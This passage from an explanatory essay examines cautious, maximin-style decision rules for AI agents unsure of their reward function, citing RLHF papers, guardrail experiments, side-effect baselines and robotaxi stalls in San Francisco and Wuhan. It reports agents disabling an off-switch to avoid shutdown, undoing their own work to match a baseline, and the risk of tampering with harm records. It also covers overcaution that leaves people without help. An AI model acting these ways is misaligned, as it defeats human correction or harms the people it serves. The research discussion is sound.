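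The same work also has a theorem in favor of caution. In one problem with four actions, an agent that acts on its best estimate of the weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has, while the cautious agent's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The first agent does badly because one action rarely appears in the data, so its estimated reward can be far too high.

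Later work has mostly used an existing model as the reference point. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) keeps a reference vector and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty relative to it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train a language model to achieve the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline policy across a family of reward models. On unbiased preference data, this did about as well as earlier methods that train directly on the comparisons, and it did significantly better on biased data.

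Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a single cautious reward model instead. They look for the reward function $r$ that solves

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\,\big(V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\beta\,L(r)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts people's choices. The reward model tries to show that even the best policy gains little over the reference, but it pays a price for contradicting the data. This $\beta$ controls the pessimism. If it is large, only reward functions that fit the data closely are worth considering, and if it is small, the reward model can be gloomier than the evidence supports.

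They tested this on a summarization task in which the model wrote several summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. With the cautious reward model, its summaries won 39.2% of comparisons against human-written ones, up from 32.0% with an ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy moved far from that model and still performed well, so an agent can measure its gains against a reference policy without staying close to it.

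However, caution often does pull the policy toward the reference. Fisch and colleagues show that their worst-case objective is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a penalty on responses that look unusual compared with those of the model before reinforcement learning. They note that too strict a penalty limits how much the model can improve, while too weak a penalty lets it exploit mistakes in the reward.

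All of these systems have a useful default behavior, which the household robot may lack. If no change is acceptable under every candidate reward function, a chatbot keeps answering as its reference model would, which is usually much more useful than not answering. But it also keeps the reference model's faults, unless they count as faults under every candidate.

### Ignoring the least likely disasters

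With a better reference point, the agent still rejects any action that even one candidate reward function scores below the reference. Designers who want the agent to depart from the reference more often can limit how much of the candidate set it considers.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called k-of-N. The agent draws N reward functions from its beliefs (N here is a number, not the null action) and scores a policy by its average value under the k worst of them. The score is close to the ordinary worst case when k = 1 and N is large, and it is the ordinary average when k = N. The agent repeats the draw many times, each time adjusting its policy to do better under the k worst functions.

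In the running example, suppose the agent considers $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_4$ equally likely, draws a sample of them at random, and scores B by its worst result under the functions drawn. B gains 5 under $r_1$ and 6 under $r_2$, and loses 1 under $r_4$. With four draws, B's average score is 16/81, or about 0.2, so the agent prefers B to doing nothing. With five draws, the average is about −0.2, so the agent does nothing. But if $r_4$ has a probability of only 1%, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equally likely, it takes about 180 draws before the agent prefers doing nothing. An unlikely candidate has little influence because it is seldom drawn.

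Mohammedalamen and colleagues first tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The agent earns 1 for naming the digit and 0 for a wrong answer, and it can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25. Nobody tells it that asking for help is the cautious option. After training on digits, it sees pictures of clothing or letters. Its beliefs come from 2,000 neural networks that each learned the reward function from the same digits but started from different random settings. The networks predict similar rewards for digits, but their predictions often differ for other pictures, such as a boot. They all learned that asking for help earns 0.25, so its value is nearly the same under every candidate reward function.

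An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing pictures. An agent that planned for the worst of 20 networks asked for help with 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters. Most of the letters it tried to name looked like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. It also stayed useful on digits it had not seen before. All the agents named between 96% and 99% of these digits correctly, and the most cautious one asked for help with only 2%.

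Those results come from a version where the agent picks the worst networks separately for each picture. When it instead had to pick the networks that were worst on average over all the pictures, it asked for help with only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. A network that predicts a low reward for one boot may predict a high reward for another, so the low predictions average out. The same thing happens in Lavaland when the robot takes the minimum over a whole route.

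Other versions had a less obvious cautious option. In one, asking for help earned a reward of 0.05 if a signal showed that help was available, but a penalty of 11/9 if it wasn't, equal to the largest penalty for a wrong answer. The cautious agents asked for help with clothing only when it was available. When it wasn't, they chose digits with smaller penalties for being wrong. Fixing "ask for help" as the null action would have set the wrong default for half of these situations.

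In a driving task, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but could appear on the road in the test. The agent received a reward of 1 for each space it moved forward and a penalty of twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Agents that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Some of the networks predicted that hitting an obstacle on the road would bring as large a penalty as hitting one in a ditch, and this was enough to change the agent's driving without making it stop.

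The method depends on the agent having seen enough to recognize a safe option. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1% of the digits, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks hadn't learned that help always earned about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, lowering k made the agent ask for help more often again, and the effect was even stronger than with all the digits. The tests also covered only agents that know how their actions affect the world and are uncertain only about the reward.

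### How many theories a guardrail should consult

Bengio and colleagues adjust the candidate set more directly, using the guardrail described earlier, which vetoes an action if it looks too dangerous under any plausible theory. They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule the expert who is right. Following the most worried member avoids that, but the committee may include someone who considers every action too dangerous.

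As before, a theory stays on the committee if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. Suppose there are four theories about an action:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 60% |

With $\alpha=1$, the guardrail uses only theory 1 and estimates the risk at 1%. With $\alpha=0.25$, it adds theory 2, and the estimate rises to 3%. With $\alpha=0.05$, it adds theory 3, and the estimate rises to 5%. With $\alpha=0.01$, it uses all four theories and estimates the risk at 60%. The average over all four theories is 3.1%. If the designer allows risks of up to 4%, the action passes with $\alpha=1$, with $\alpha=0.25$, or if the guardrail uses the average.

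The test environment made it impossible to get the full reward without explosions. An action explodes if its reward exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues set that threshold at roughly the average reward of the best action, to imitate cases where something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Rewards vary around each action's average with a standard deviation of 1, so an action whose average equals the threshold explodes half the time. To keep the risk to 1%, the guardrail can allow only actions whose average is at least about 2.3 below the threshold.

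For comparison, Bengio and colleagues included a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true theory. It had almost no explosions when the permitted risk was small, but many when it was 10% per action. A guardrail that averaged over all the theories had no explosions when the permitted risk was small, but frequent ones when it was larger, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

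No value of $\alpha$ reliably improved on averaging. The guardrail blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was near 0 and almost nothing when it was near 1. In between, it behaved much like the average, sometimes better on both reward and safety and sometimes worse on both. A fourth design multiplied each theory's probability by its predicted risk and used the risk estimate of the theory with the highest product. In the example above, that is theory 4, with a risk estimate of 60%. In the tests, this guardrail was about as cautious as one with $\alpha$ near 0.

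A small $\alpha$ protects against one danger that data can't reveal in time. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well. A guardrail that uses both theories can treat tampering with the records as harmful before any tampering has happened. If these two theories were equally probable and there were no others, any $\alpha$ above 0.5 would drop one of them, and it might drop the one that predicts actual harm.

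The digit task came much closer to combining safety with usefulness. Its candidates agreed about familiar pictures and disagreed about unfamiliar ones, so caution did little to reduce the agent's usefulness on the familiar ones. In the bandit test, the agent faces a new reward function in each episode, and the actions with the highest rewards are also the dangerous ones. Adjusting the level of pessimism can't remove that conflict. Bengio and colleagues list limiting excessive caution as an open problem.

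### Whether these repairs bring back the judgment maximin was meant to avoid

A critic can fairly ask how much of Wald's original rule remains after these changes. Wald proposed it for statisticians who had no prior probabilities, but the guardrail compares the probabilities of theories, and k-of-N draws reward functions from the agent's beliefs. k-of-N also needs the reward functions to share a common scale. With five draws in the running example, the agent did nothing. Dividing the $r_4$ column by a million would make it choose B, but would not change plain maximin's choice. Changing only the reference point was enough to select N, A or B from the same three candidates.

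Maximin already depends on judgment, because someone has to decide which reward functions go in the set. Any function in the set can block an action by itself, while those left out have no influence. A designer who includes every function to avoid this decision will include opposite pairs, which block every action. A parameter such as $\alpha$ at least makes the decision visible and lets the designer test other values.

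The judgment can also require less than a full set of probabilities. The guardrail's guarantee requires only a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability, so a designer who is confident that this prior is at least one in a thousand can choose $\alpha$ without knowing the prior exactly. But near the cutoff, a small change in $\alpha$ can make the risk estimate jump, which doesn't happen with averaging. In the example with four theories, raising $\alpha$ from 0.019 to 0.021 removes theory 4 and lowers the estimated risk from 60% to 5%.

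Known facts can sometimes settle the reference point. A company knows how its current strategy performs, and the agent in the digit task had seen the reward for asking for help thousands of times. But that agent observed rewards as numbers, so all its candidates had the same zero and the same scale. An agent that learns from human comparisons doesn't observe a shared zero or scale, so its designer has to choose a reference point for reasons that aren't in the data.

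Changing the reference point also can't undo the effect of opposite candidates. If the set contains $v$ and $-v$, an agent whose reference point is training behavior will keep $v$ where it was in training, just as an agent whose reference point is the null action leaves $v$ alone. To get the agent to raise or lower $v$ from there, the designer has to remove one of the two candidates or give it less weight, which means deciding whether $v$ measures something good.

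Such decisions are easier to defend when people can understand the units. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, let doctors choose among blood pressure treatments as long as the expected loss, compared with the best possible result under each model, stays within a limit. With a limit of 0.03 years of healthy life, or about 11 days, doctors could offer a choice of treatments to 93.6% of some 32 million patients. A doctor can judge whether 11 days is acceptable because every model uses the same unit. Two candidate reward functions for a household robot may have no unit in common, so a loss of 0.03 could be a speck of dust under one and a broken mug under the other.

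## Whether doing nothing is safe

Taylor's design and the tables with $r_4$ give doing nothing a value of 0 under every candidate reward function. This only sets the zero point of each candidate's scale. Calling inaction a safe default makes the further claim that its actual outcome is tolerable whichever candidate is correct.

Suppose a household robot sees a pan smoking on the stove. One candidate reward function, meant to protect the house, assigns −1,000 to leaving the stove on and 0 to switching it off. The other, meant to prevent interference with the cook, assigns 0 to leaving the stove on and −10 to switching it off. If both functions use the same scale, the worst value is −1,000 for leaving the stove on and −10 for switching it off, so a maximin agent switches it off.

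If the designer instead gives doing nothing a value of 0 under both candidates, switching the stove off gains 1,000 under one and loses 10 under the other, so the agent leaves it on. Neither candidate's preferences have changed, but the fire now counts only as a gain from acting, not as a loss from doing nothing, and under this rule no gain can make up for a loss. Minimax regret would give doing nothing a regret of 1,000. A defender of inaction has to show that such fires won't happen, or that someone else will put them out.

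### Four things called doing nothing

Designers use "doing nothing" to mean at least four things: the agent sends no command, it keeps things in their present state, it shuts down, or events run as if it had never existed. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use the last meaning in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, where they compare the active AI with a world in which nobody managed to turn it on.

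For a robot standing in a quiet room, all four come to much the same thing. They don't for a self-driving car that is approaching a bend on a motorway at 110 km/h:

| Meaning of doing nothing | What happens |
|---|---|
| Send no new command | The wheels keep pointing straight ahead, and the car leaves its lane in the bend |
| Stay in the present state | The car holds its lane and speed, even if the traffic ahead has stopped |
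| Shut down | The car loses power and comes to rest wherever it happens to be, perhaps in a traffic lane |
| Run events as if the agent had never existed | The car isn't on the motorway, or a person is driving it |

If the bend has a radius of one kilometer, a car that goes straight on is about half a meter off course after one second and over four meters off after three, more than the width of a lane. Staying in the present state could also mean staying in the same place, but the car can't do that because it needs about 58 meters to stop, even braking hard at 8 meters per second squared. A designer could have the car steer to the roadside before it shuts down, but that maneuver takes skill.

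No command can produce the outcome in the last row once the car is on the road. Taylor's guarantee holds because shutting down is always available and always scores 0. If 0 is instead the value of a world without the car, every option open to the car may score below 0, and the agent can no longer be sure of doing at least as well as the reference point.

### Inaction baselines

Research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while doing its task, has produced exact definitions of inaction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for moving the world away from a baseline state:

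$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works well if only the agent changes anything, but otherwise an agent trying to preserve that state can interfere with other people. In one of the paper's test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so with two of the three measures of deviation, the agent took the dish off the belt.

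The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to take it. But when the task is to prevent something, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

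Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their penalty uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could still earn under auxiliary function $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. If $a$ is $\varnothing$, every term in the penalty is zero, so doing nothing is never penalized. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI systems, builds on this method and still measures impact from a baseline action that the designer has to choose.

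Doing nothing gets a zero in this formula by definition, whatever it leads to. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where sending no command leads to a crash at almost any moment. Because the agent compares its actions with a crash, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they note that it is hard to define without referring to the task.

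How long the agent does nothing also matters. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that people will switch off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. If an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The penalty would be about 250 if disabling the switch were compared with doing nothing until the shutdown. In their tests, the agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch.

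An agent that has already begun a task may also leave a hazard by stopping. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door on its way to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty that looks ahead penalizes the agent for opening the door, but by the same amount whether or not the agent then closes it. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing from that point on, and once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start, before the door was opened. But that is the baseline that led the earlier agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

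They also explain that a baseline represents what happens by default "rather than a safe course of action." Doing nothing can lead to a bad outcome, but that outcome doesn't count as a side effect because the agent didn't cause it. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a designer who wants to prevent the harm regardless of its cause can't rely on a zero penalty alone.

### Sunstein's paralysis argument

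The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point about governments. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should guard against possible harms before they are proven. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers a strong version, under which a possible threat to people or nature requires regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this version gives no guidance because every course of action, including not regulating, carries some such risk and is therefore forbidden.

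One of Sunstein's cases is arsenic in American drinking water. The limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. In the worst case, the old limit would cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending that much could also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory costs, so $200 million might lead to as many as 30 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency was also concerned that higher costs would lead people to use contaminated private wells.

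Maximin is less helpless than the strong principle, because it compares how bad the worst cases are. But its answer can depend on which option counts as doing nothing. Take two simplified hypotheses and leave out the wells. If arsenic is very dangerous, the new limit saves all 100 lives and costs none. If it is only slightly dangerous, the new limit saves 6 lives and costs 30:

| Option | Arsenic very dangerous | Arsenic slightly dangerous | Worst value |
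|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit at 50 | −100 | −6 | −100 |
| Lower the limit to 10 | 0 | −30 | −30 |

When outcomes are measured in deaths, maximin selects the lower limit. When keeping the current limit counts as 0 under both hypotheses, maximin keeps whichever limit is in force. If the old limit is in force, lowering it gains 100 lives under one hypothesis and loses 24 under the other, so maximin keeps the old limit. If the lower limit is already in force, going back loses 100 lives or gains 24, so maximin keeps the lower limit. Minimax regret selects the lower limit in every case, because its largest regret is 24 lives, compared with 100 for the old limit.

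Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* suggests why people seldom notice the risks of leaving things alone. They dislike losses far more than they like equal gains, so a harm from a new policy seems worse to them than missing out on an equal benefit. Many also believe that nature is benign and that most danger comes from human intervention. An agent that scores every option by its gain over doing nothing has a similar bias built in.

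### When maximin is reasonable

Critics reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the possible harms of regulating and not regulating are usually unequal. If one option risks severe harm and the other only modest harm, the principle rules out only the first.

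The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed this reply in 2006 by limiting when maximin applies. His conditions come from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision maker must have little or no reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are, and must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. That minimum must be acceptable, and the options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable possible outcomes. The threats must also be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where the buyer accepts a bearable loss, the premium, for protection against an unbearable one.

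Gardiner's conditions do not justify using maximin to choose N in the running example. Under $r_4$, acting loses only 1, which is hardly unacceptable on the scale of that table, and the forgone gain of 5 or 6 from B is worth caring about.

An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows why the guaranteed minimum has to be acceptable. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would help. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, which scores −5, while the death of the lake scores −12:

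| Option | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because its worst value is −12, compared with −17 for the treatment. Minimax regret selects the treatment, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers maximin's choice the precautionary one, because it avoids the worst outcome in the table. But doing nothing guarantees only that nothing worse than the death of the lake will happen. If a dead lake is unacceptable, the case falls outside Gardiner's conditions, even though doing nothing has the best worst case.

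Few real choices may satisfy all the conditions of Gardiner's principle. Greg Bognar, another philosopher, argues that the principle is redundant, because where it does apply, treating all outcomes as equally likely and maximizing expected value leads to the same choice, and that method also works elsewhere. For example, suppose a safe option is worth 10 and a risky one is worth either 12 or −1,000. With equal probabilities, the risky option averages −494, so both methods select the safe one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that equal probabilities create an illusion of control when nobody knows the real ones, and that Bognar's method gives no special weight to catastrophes.

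Even if that objection succeeds, Gardiner's principle covers only a narrow range of cases. This matters a great deal for a machine that uses maximin in every decision, because people usually care about the gains from its work. Where the other conditions hold, someone still has to find out whether the outcome of doing nothing is acceptable.

### When robotaxis stopped in San Francisco

Self-driving cars offer some evidence, because they usually stop when uncertain. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many of them asked for confirmation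 that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Waymo suspended the service at about 6 p.m.

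The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later put the number of stalled Waymo cars at over 1,500. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once left on hold for 53 minutes (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). In January 2026, a Waymo representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

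These cars were unsure about the road, not about which reward function was correct. But a maximin agent that stalls and waits for instructions would be in the same position, and the cars' waiting did harm. It is less clear whether waiting did more harm than driving on would have, because nobody has reported how many collisions the confirmation checks prevented.

Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it reports that they worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed management, saying it couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

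During the outage, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park. It later began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. A parked car and a car waiting in an intersection are both doing nothing, but the one in the intersection can block an ambulance.

A mass stop in China was closer to the motorway example. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on the night of March 31, 2026. Caixin Global (2026) attributed the safety stops to a suspected system failure and reported minor collisions but no injuries. The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

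### Evidence that a null action is safe

Designers can't establish that inaction is safe for every system, but they can test it for a particular one. A hypothesis $h$ now includes both a candidate reward function and an account of the circumstances, such as a power cut. Let $W_h(m)$ be the lowest value that could plausibly result under $h$ if $m$ copies of the agent do nothing at once, and let $\ell_h$ be the lowest value that people would accept. The null action is a safe default if

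$$W_h(m)\ge \ell_h$$

for every serious hypothesis $h$ and every number of copies $m$ up to the size of the fleet.

Designers can't run this test on gains over the null action, because the null action's gain over itself is always 0. They have to compare the outcome of doing nothing with another outcome, the limit. For a robotaxi, the limit might be a one-hour delay in which nobody gets hurt and no emergency vehicle has to wait. Because the limit is an outcome rather than a number, shifting or rescaling a candidate's rewards doesn't change how the two outcomes rank under that candidate.

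Evidence that doing nothing is safe has to cover the situations in which the agent will actually stall, including halfway through a task, and how long each stall lasts. A car that blocks a street for ten seconds does less harm than one that blocks it for an hour. Tests of a single copy aren't enough, because many copies may stall at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stalled 1% of the time. If the cars stall independently, about 10 are stalled at any moment, and there are almost never more than 50. If they all stall for the same reason, the average is still 10, but 1% of the time all 1,000 are stalled together. Copies with the same software and the same candidate reward functions are likely to be closer to the second case.

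Human help can run out in the same way. Five operators who each need a minute per car can handle 300 requests an hour. That is plenty if a fleet of 1,000 cars sends 100 requests an hour, but if all 1,000 send requests at once, the last car waits 200 minutes.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an uncertain agent pause, identify what is missing, and then ask for clarification, check the facts or hand the decision to someone else, keeping a record of what happened. This is better than stopping silently, but Waymo's cars were already asking people for help, and a handoff is safe only if it is safe to wait for an answer.

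Doing nothing should be quite safe for some systems. If an agent that drafts routine letters stalls, people can write the letters themselves, and even if a million copies stalled, the main loss would be time. Cohen describes stalling as a graceful failure, which fits such an agent well but fits a car in a traffic lane much less.

A system that fails the test shouldn't necessarily act instead. Under $r_3$, doing nothing is terrible, but so is everything else. When the status quo may be as bad as any alternative, maximin again ranks all the options equally. Where a better fallback exists, designers can make it the null action and apply the test to it. For a car, this might be pulling over, which requires working steering, a free space at the roadside and enough knowledge of the road to reach it.

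## Whether a stalled agent can learn enough to act again

A robotaxi that has pulled over safely can wait a few minutes for instructions without much harm, but it is useless as a taxi if it never drives again. Inaction is easier to defend if it is temporary, and it will be temporary only if the agent can learn something that makes acting the maximin choice.

### When a question can't raise the worst case

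Suppose the household robot can ask its owner which of $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_4$ is correct. The answer is always right, and asking costs 1 under every candidate. The robot then does A under $r_1$, B under $r_2$ and nothing under $r_4$. The table measures regret against the best option without the cost of asking:

| Plan | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_4$ | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
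| B without asking | 5 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| N without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask, then take the best option | 7 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A maximin agent doesn't ask, because if $r_4$ is correct, it would lose 1 unit of reward to learn that it should do nothing, which it can do without asking. It would still not ask if the loss were smaller, unless the loss were zero. A minimax regret agent asks, and would accept a loss of up to 3 for the answer, or up to 12/7 if it can randomize.

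No evidence can get the agent more under a candidate than the best option is worth there. Even perfect information can therefore raise its guarantee only to

$$\min_{r}\max_{a}V_r(a)$$

Evidence can be worth no more to the agent than the difference between this ceiling and its present guarantee. Here the ceiling and the guarantee are both 0, because N is the best option under $r_4$. If N is worth 0 under every candidate, a single candidate that ranks N first makes every experiment worthless under maximin.

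If asking doesn't reduce the reward, asking and then acting is worth 8, 6 and 0. Its worst case of 0 ties with N, and a tie-breaker would favor asking. But the tie holds only if the answer is never wrong. If the owner names $r_1$ one time in a thousand when $r_4$ is correct, the plan is worth −0.001 under $r_4$, and the agent prefers N.

### Savage's ladder and the data that regret ignores

Savage, who called maximin "utterly untenable for statistics," made this objection in 1954 with the example of a ladder that might be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 whether or not it is defective. Using it means a loss of 10 from injuries if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. An agent following maximin throws the ladder away whatever the tests show. If the ladder is defective, the best available result is −1, so relying on a test that passes one defective ladder in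 a million lowers the worst-case expected value to −1.000009.

Under minimax regret, the test is worth paying for. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the smallest achievable maximum regret for a choice between two options, if the agent can randomize:

$$\frac{M_aM_b}{M_a+M_b}$$

Here $M_a$ is the most that option $a$ could beat $b$ by, and $M_b$ is the most that $b$ could beat $a$ by. If a new ladder could be better by up to 9 and the old one by up to 2, the regret is 18/11, or about 1.6. Following a test that is wrong 1% of the time lowers the regret to 0.09, so the agent would give up at least 1.5 in reward to take the test.

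*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) also uses this formula to value data that can't fully settle a question. If either option could be better by up to 10, the regret is 5. If unlimited data would narrow those two limits to 4 and 6, the regret would fall to 2.4. The data would then be worth 2.6, and a regret of 2.4 would remain.

In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski compares maximin and minimax regret in a medical trial where doctors know the success rate of an old treatment but not of a new one. Suppose the old treatment cures 60% of patients, and a planner will switch only if all ten patients in the trial recover. On average, this plan cures at most about one fewer patient per 8,000 than keeping the old treatment would, and that happens if the new treatment cures about 55%. Maximin rejects the plan because of that possible loss and keeps the old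 treatment whatever the trial shows. Minimax regret comes close to picking the treatment with the higher success rate.

But minimax regret can also lead an agent to ignore relevant data, as Parmigiani (1992) argued in reply to Savage in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*. He proved, for a class of problems with two final acts, that whenever there are at least three states, there is some experiment whose relevant data the agent would ignore.

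In the running example, suppose the owner can tell the robot whether $r_4$ is correct but can't distinguish $r_1$ from $r_2$. B's largest regret is 3, under $r_1$, and the answer doesn't reduce it. A minimax regret agent would therefore give up nothing to get the answer, even though knowing it would prevent a harm of 1 under $r_4$.

The same answer might be useful to a maximin agent. If we add 4 to the $r_4$ column, A and B are worth 3 there and N is worth 4. Without the answer, the most the robot can guarantee with a single option is 3, by choosing B. With the answer, it can do nothing under $r_4$ and choose B otherwise, which guarantees 4. The regrets haven't changed, so the answer is still worthless under minimax regret. Parmigiani also found a case in which only the regret rule ignores the data.

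*Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) defends minimax regret against this criticism. Under minimax regret, there is always some experiment worth giving up some reward to run, while under maximin there is sometimes none. For example, an experiment that identifies the correct candidate lowers every regret to zero, so an agent whose minimax regret is above zero will give up some reward to run it.

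Sadler adds that agents who maximize expected value also refuse to give anything up to run some relevant experiments. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that an action will gain 10 rather than lose 10, and a test is right 90% of the time. After a bad result the agent is still 99.1% sure, so it would act whatever the test showed, and the test is worth nothing to it.

Sadler's answer shows that minimax regret doesn't rule out learning in principle, but the experiment it describes is hypothetical. A robot's owner may not be able to say which reward function is correct, and the answers the owner can give may be of a kind that minimax regret doesn't take into account.

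### Evidence that depends on the correct reward function

Maximin can still use evidence when no candidate caps the guarantee at its present level. Taylor gives an example with two utility functions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and three outcomes. Outcome $x_1$ is worth 5 under $v_1$ and 0 under $v_2$, and $x_2$ is the reverse. A compromise, $x_3$, is worth 3 under both. Before choosing, the agent sees a signal that indicates the correct function 75% of the time.

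| Plan | Value under $v_1$ | Value under $v_2$ | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose $x_1$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose $x_3$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow the signal | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Following the signal has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is correct, so a maximin agent prefers it to the compromise, which is worth 3. The agent needs to know how likely each signal is under each function, but it doesn't need prior probabilities for the functions. If the signal were right less than 60% of the time, the agent would keep the compromise. With three independent signals, the majority is right about 84% of the time, so following it raises the guaranteed expected value to about 4.2.

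The signal helps because each function's best option is worth 5, and the agent can guarantee only 3 without it. Suppose a third function values $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 2 and $x_3$ at 3. Its best option is worth only 3, so no signal can raise the guarantee above what the compromise already provides.

The same reasoning shows how the agent can escape the deadlock between $v$ and $-v$. Suppose one action gains 5 under $v$ and loses 5 under $-v$, and a second action does the reverse. Without evidence, the agent can't guarantee more than 0. If it follows a signal that identifies the true reward function 75% of the time, it expects to gain 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 under either one. This requires both actions. If only the first is available, the agent can do no better than N under $-v$, so it still can't guarantee more than 0 and remains inactive.

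The agent also has to know how reliable the signal is. If the signal might be right only 25% of the time, following it could be worth as little as 1.25, and the agent returns to the compromise. Taylor also points out that an agent can't learn from a signal that its programmed observations $O$ have already made uninformative, a difficulty that also affected the shutdown button.

### Deciding before or after the evidence arrives

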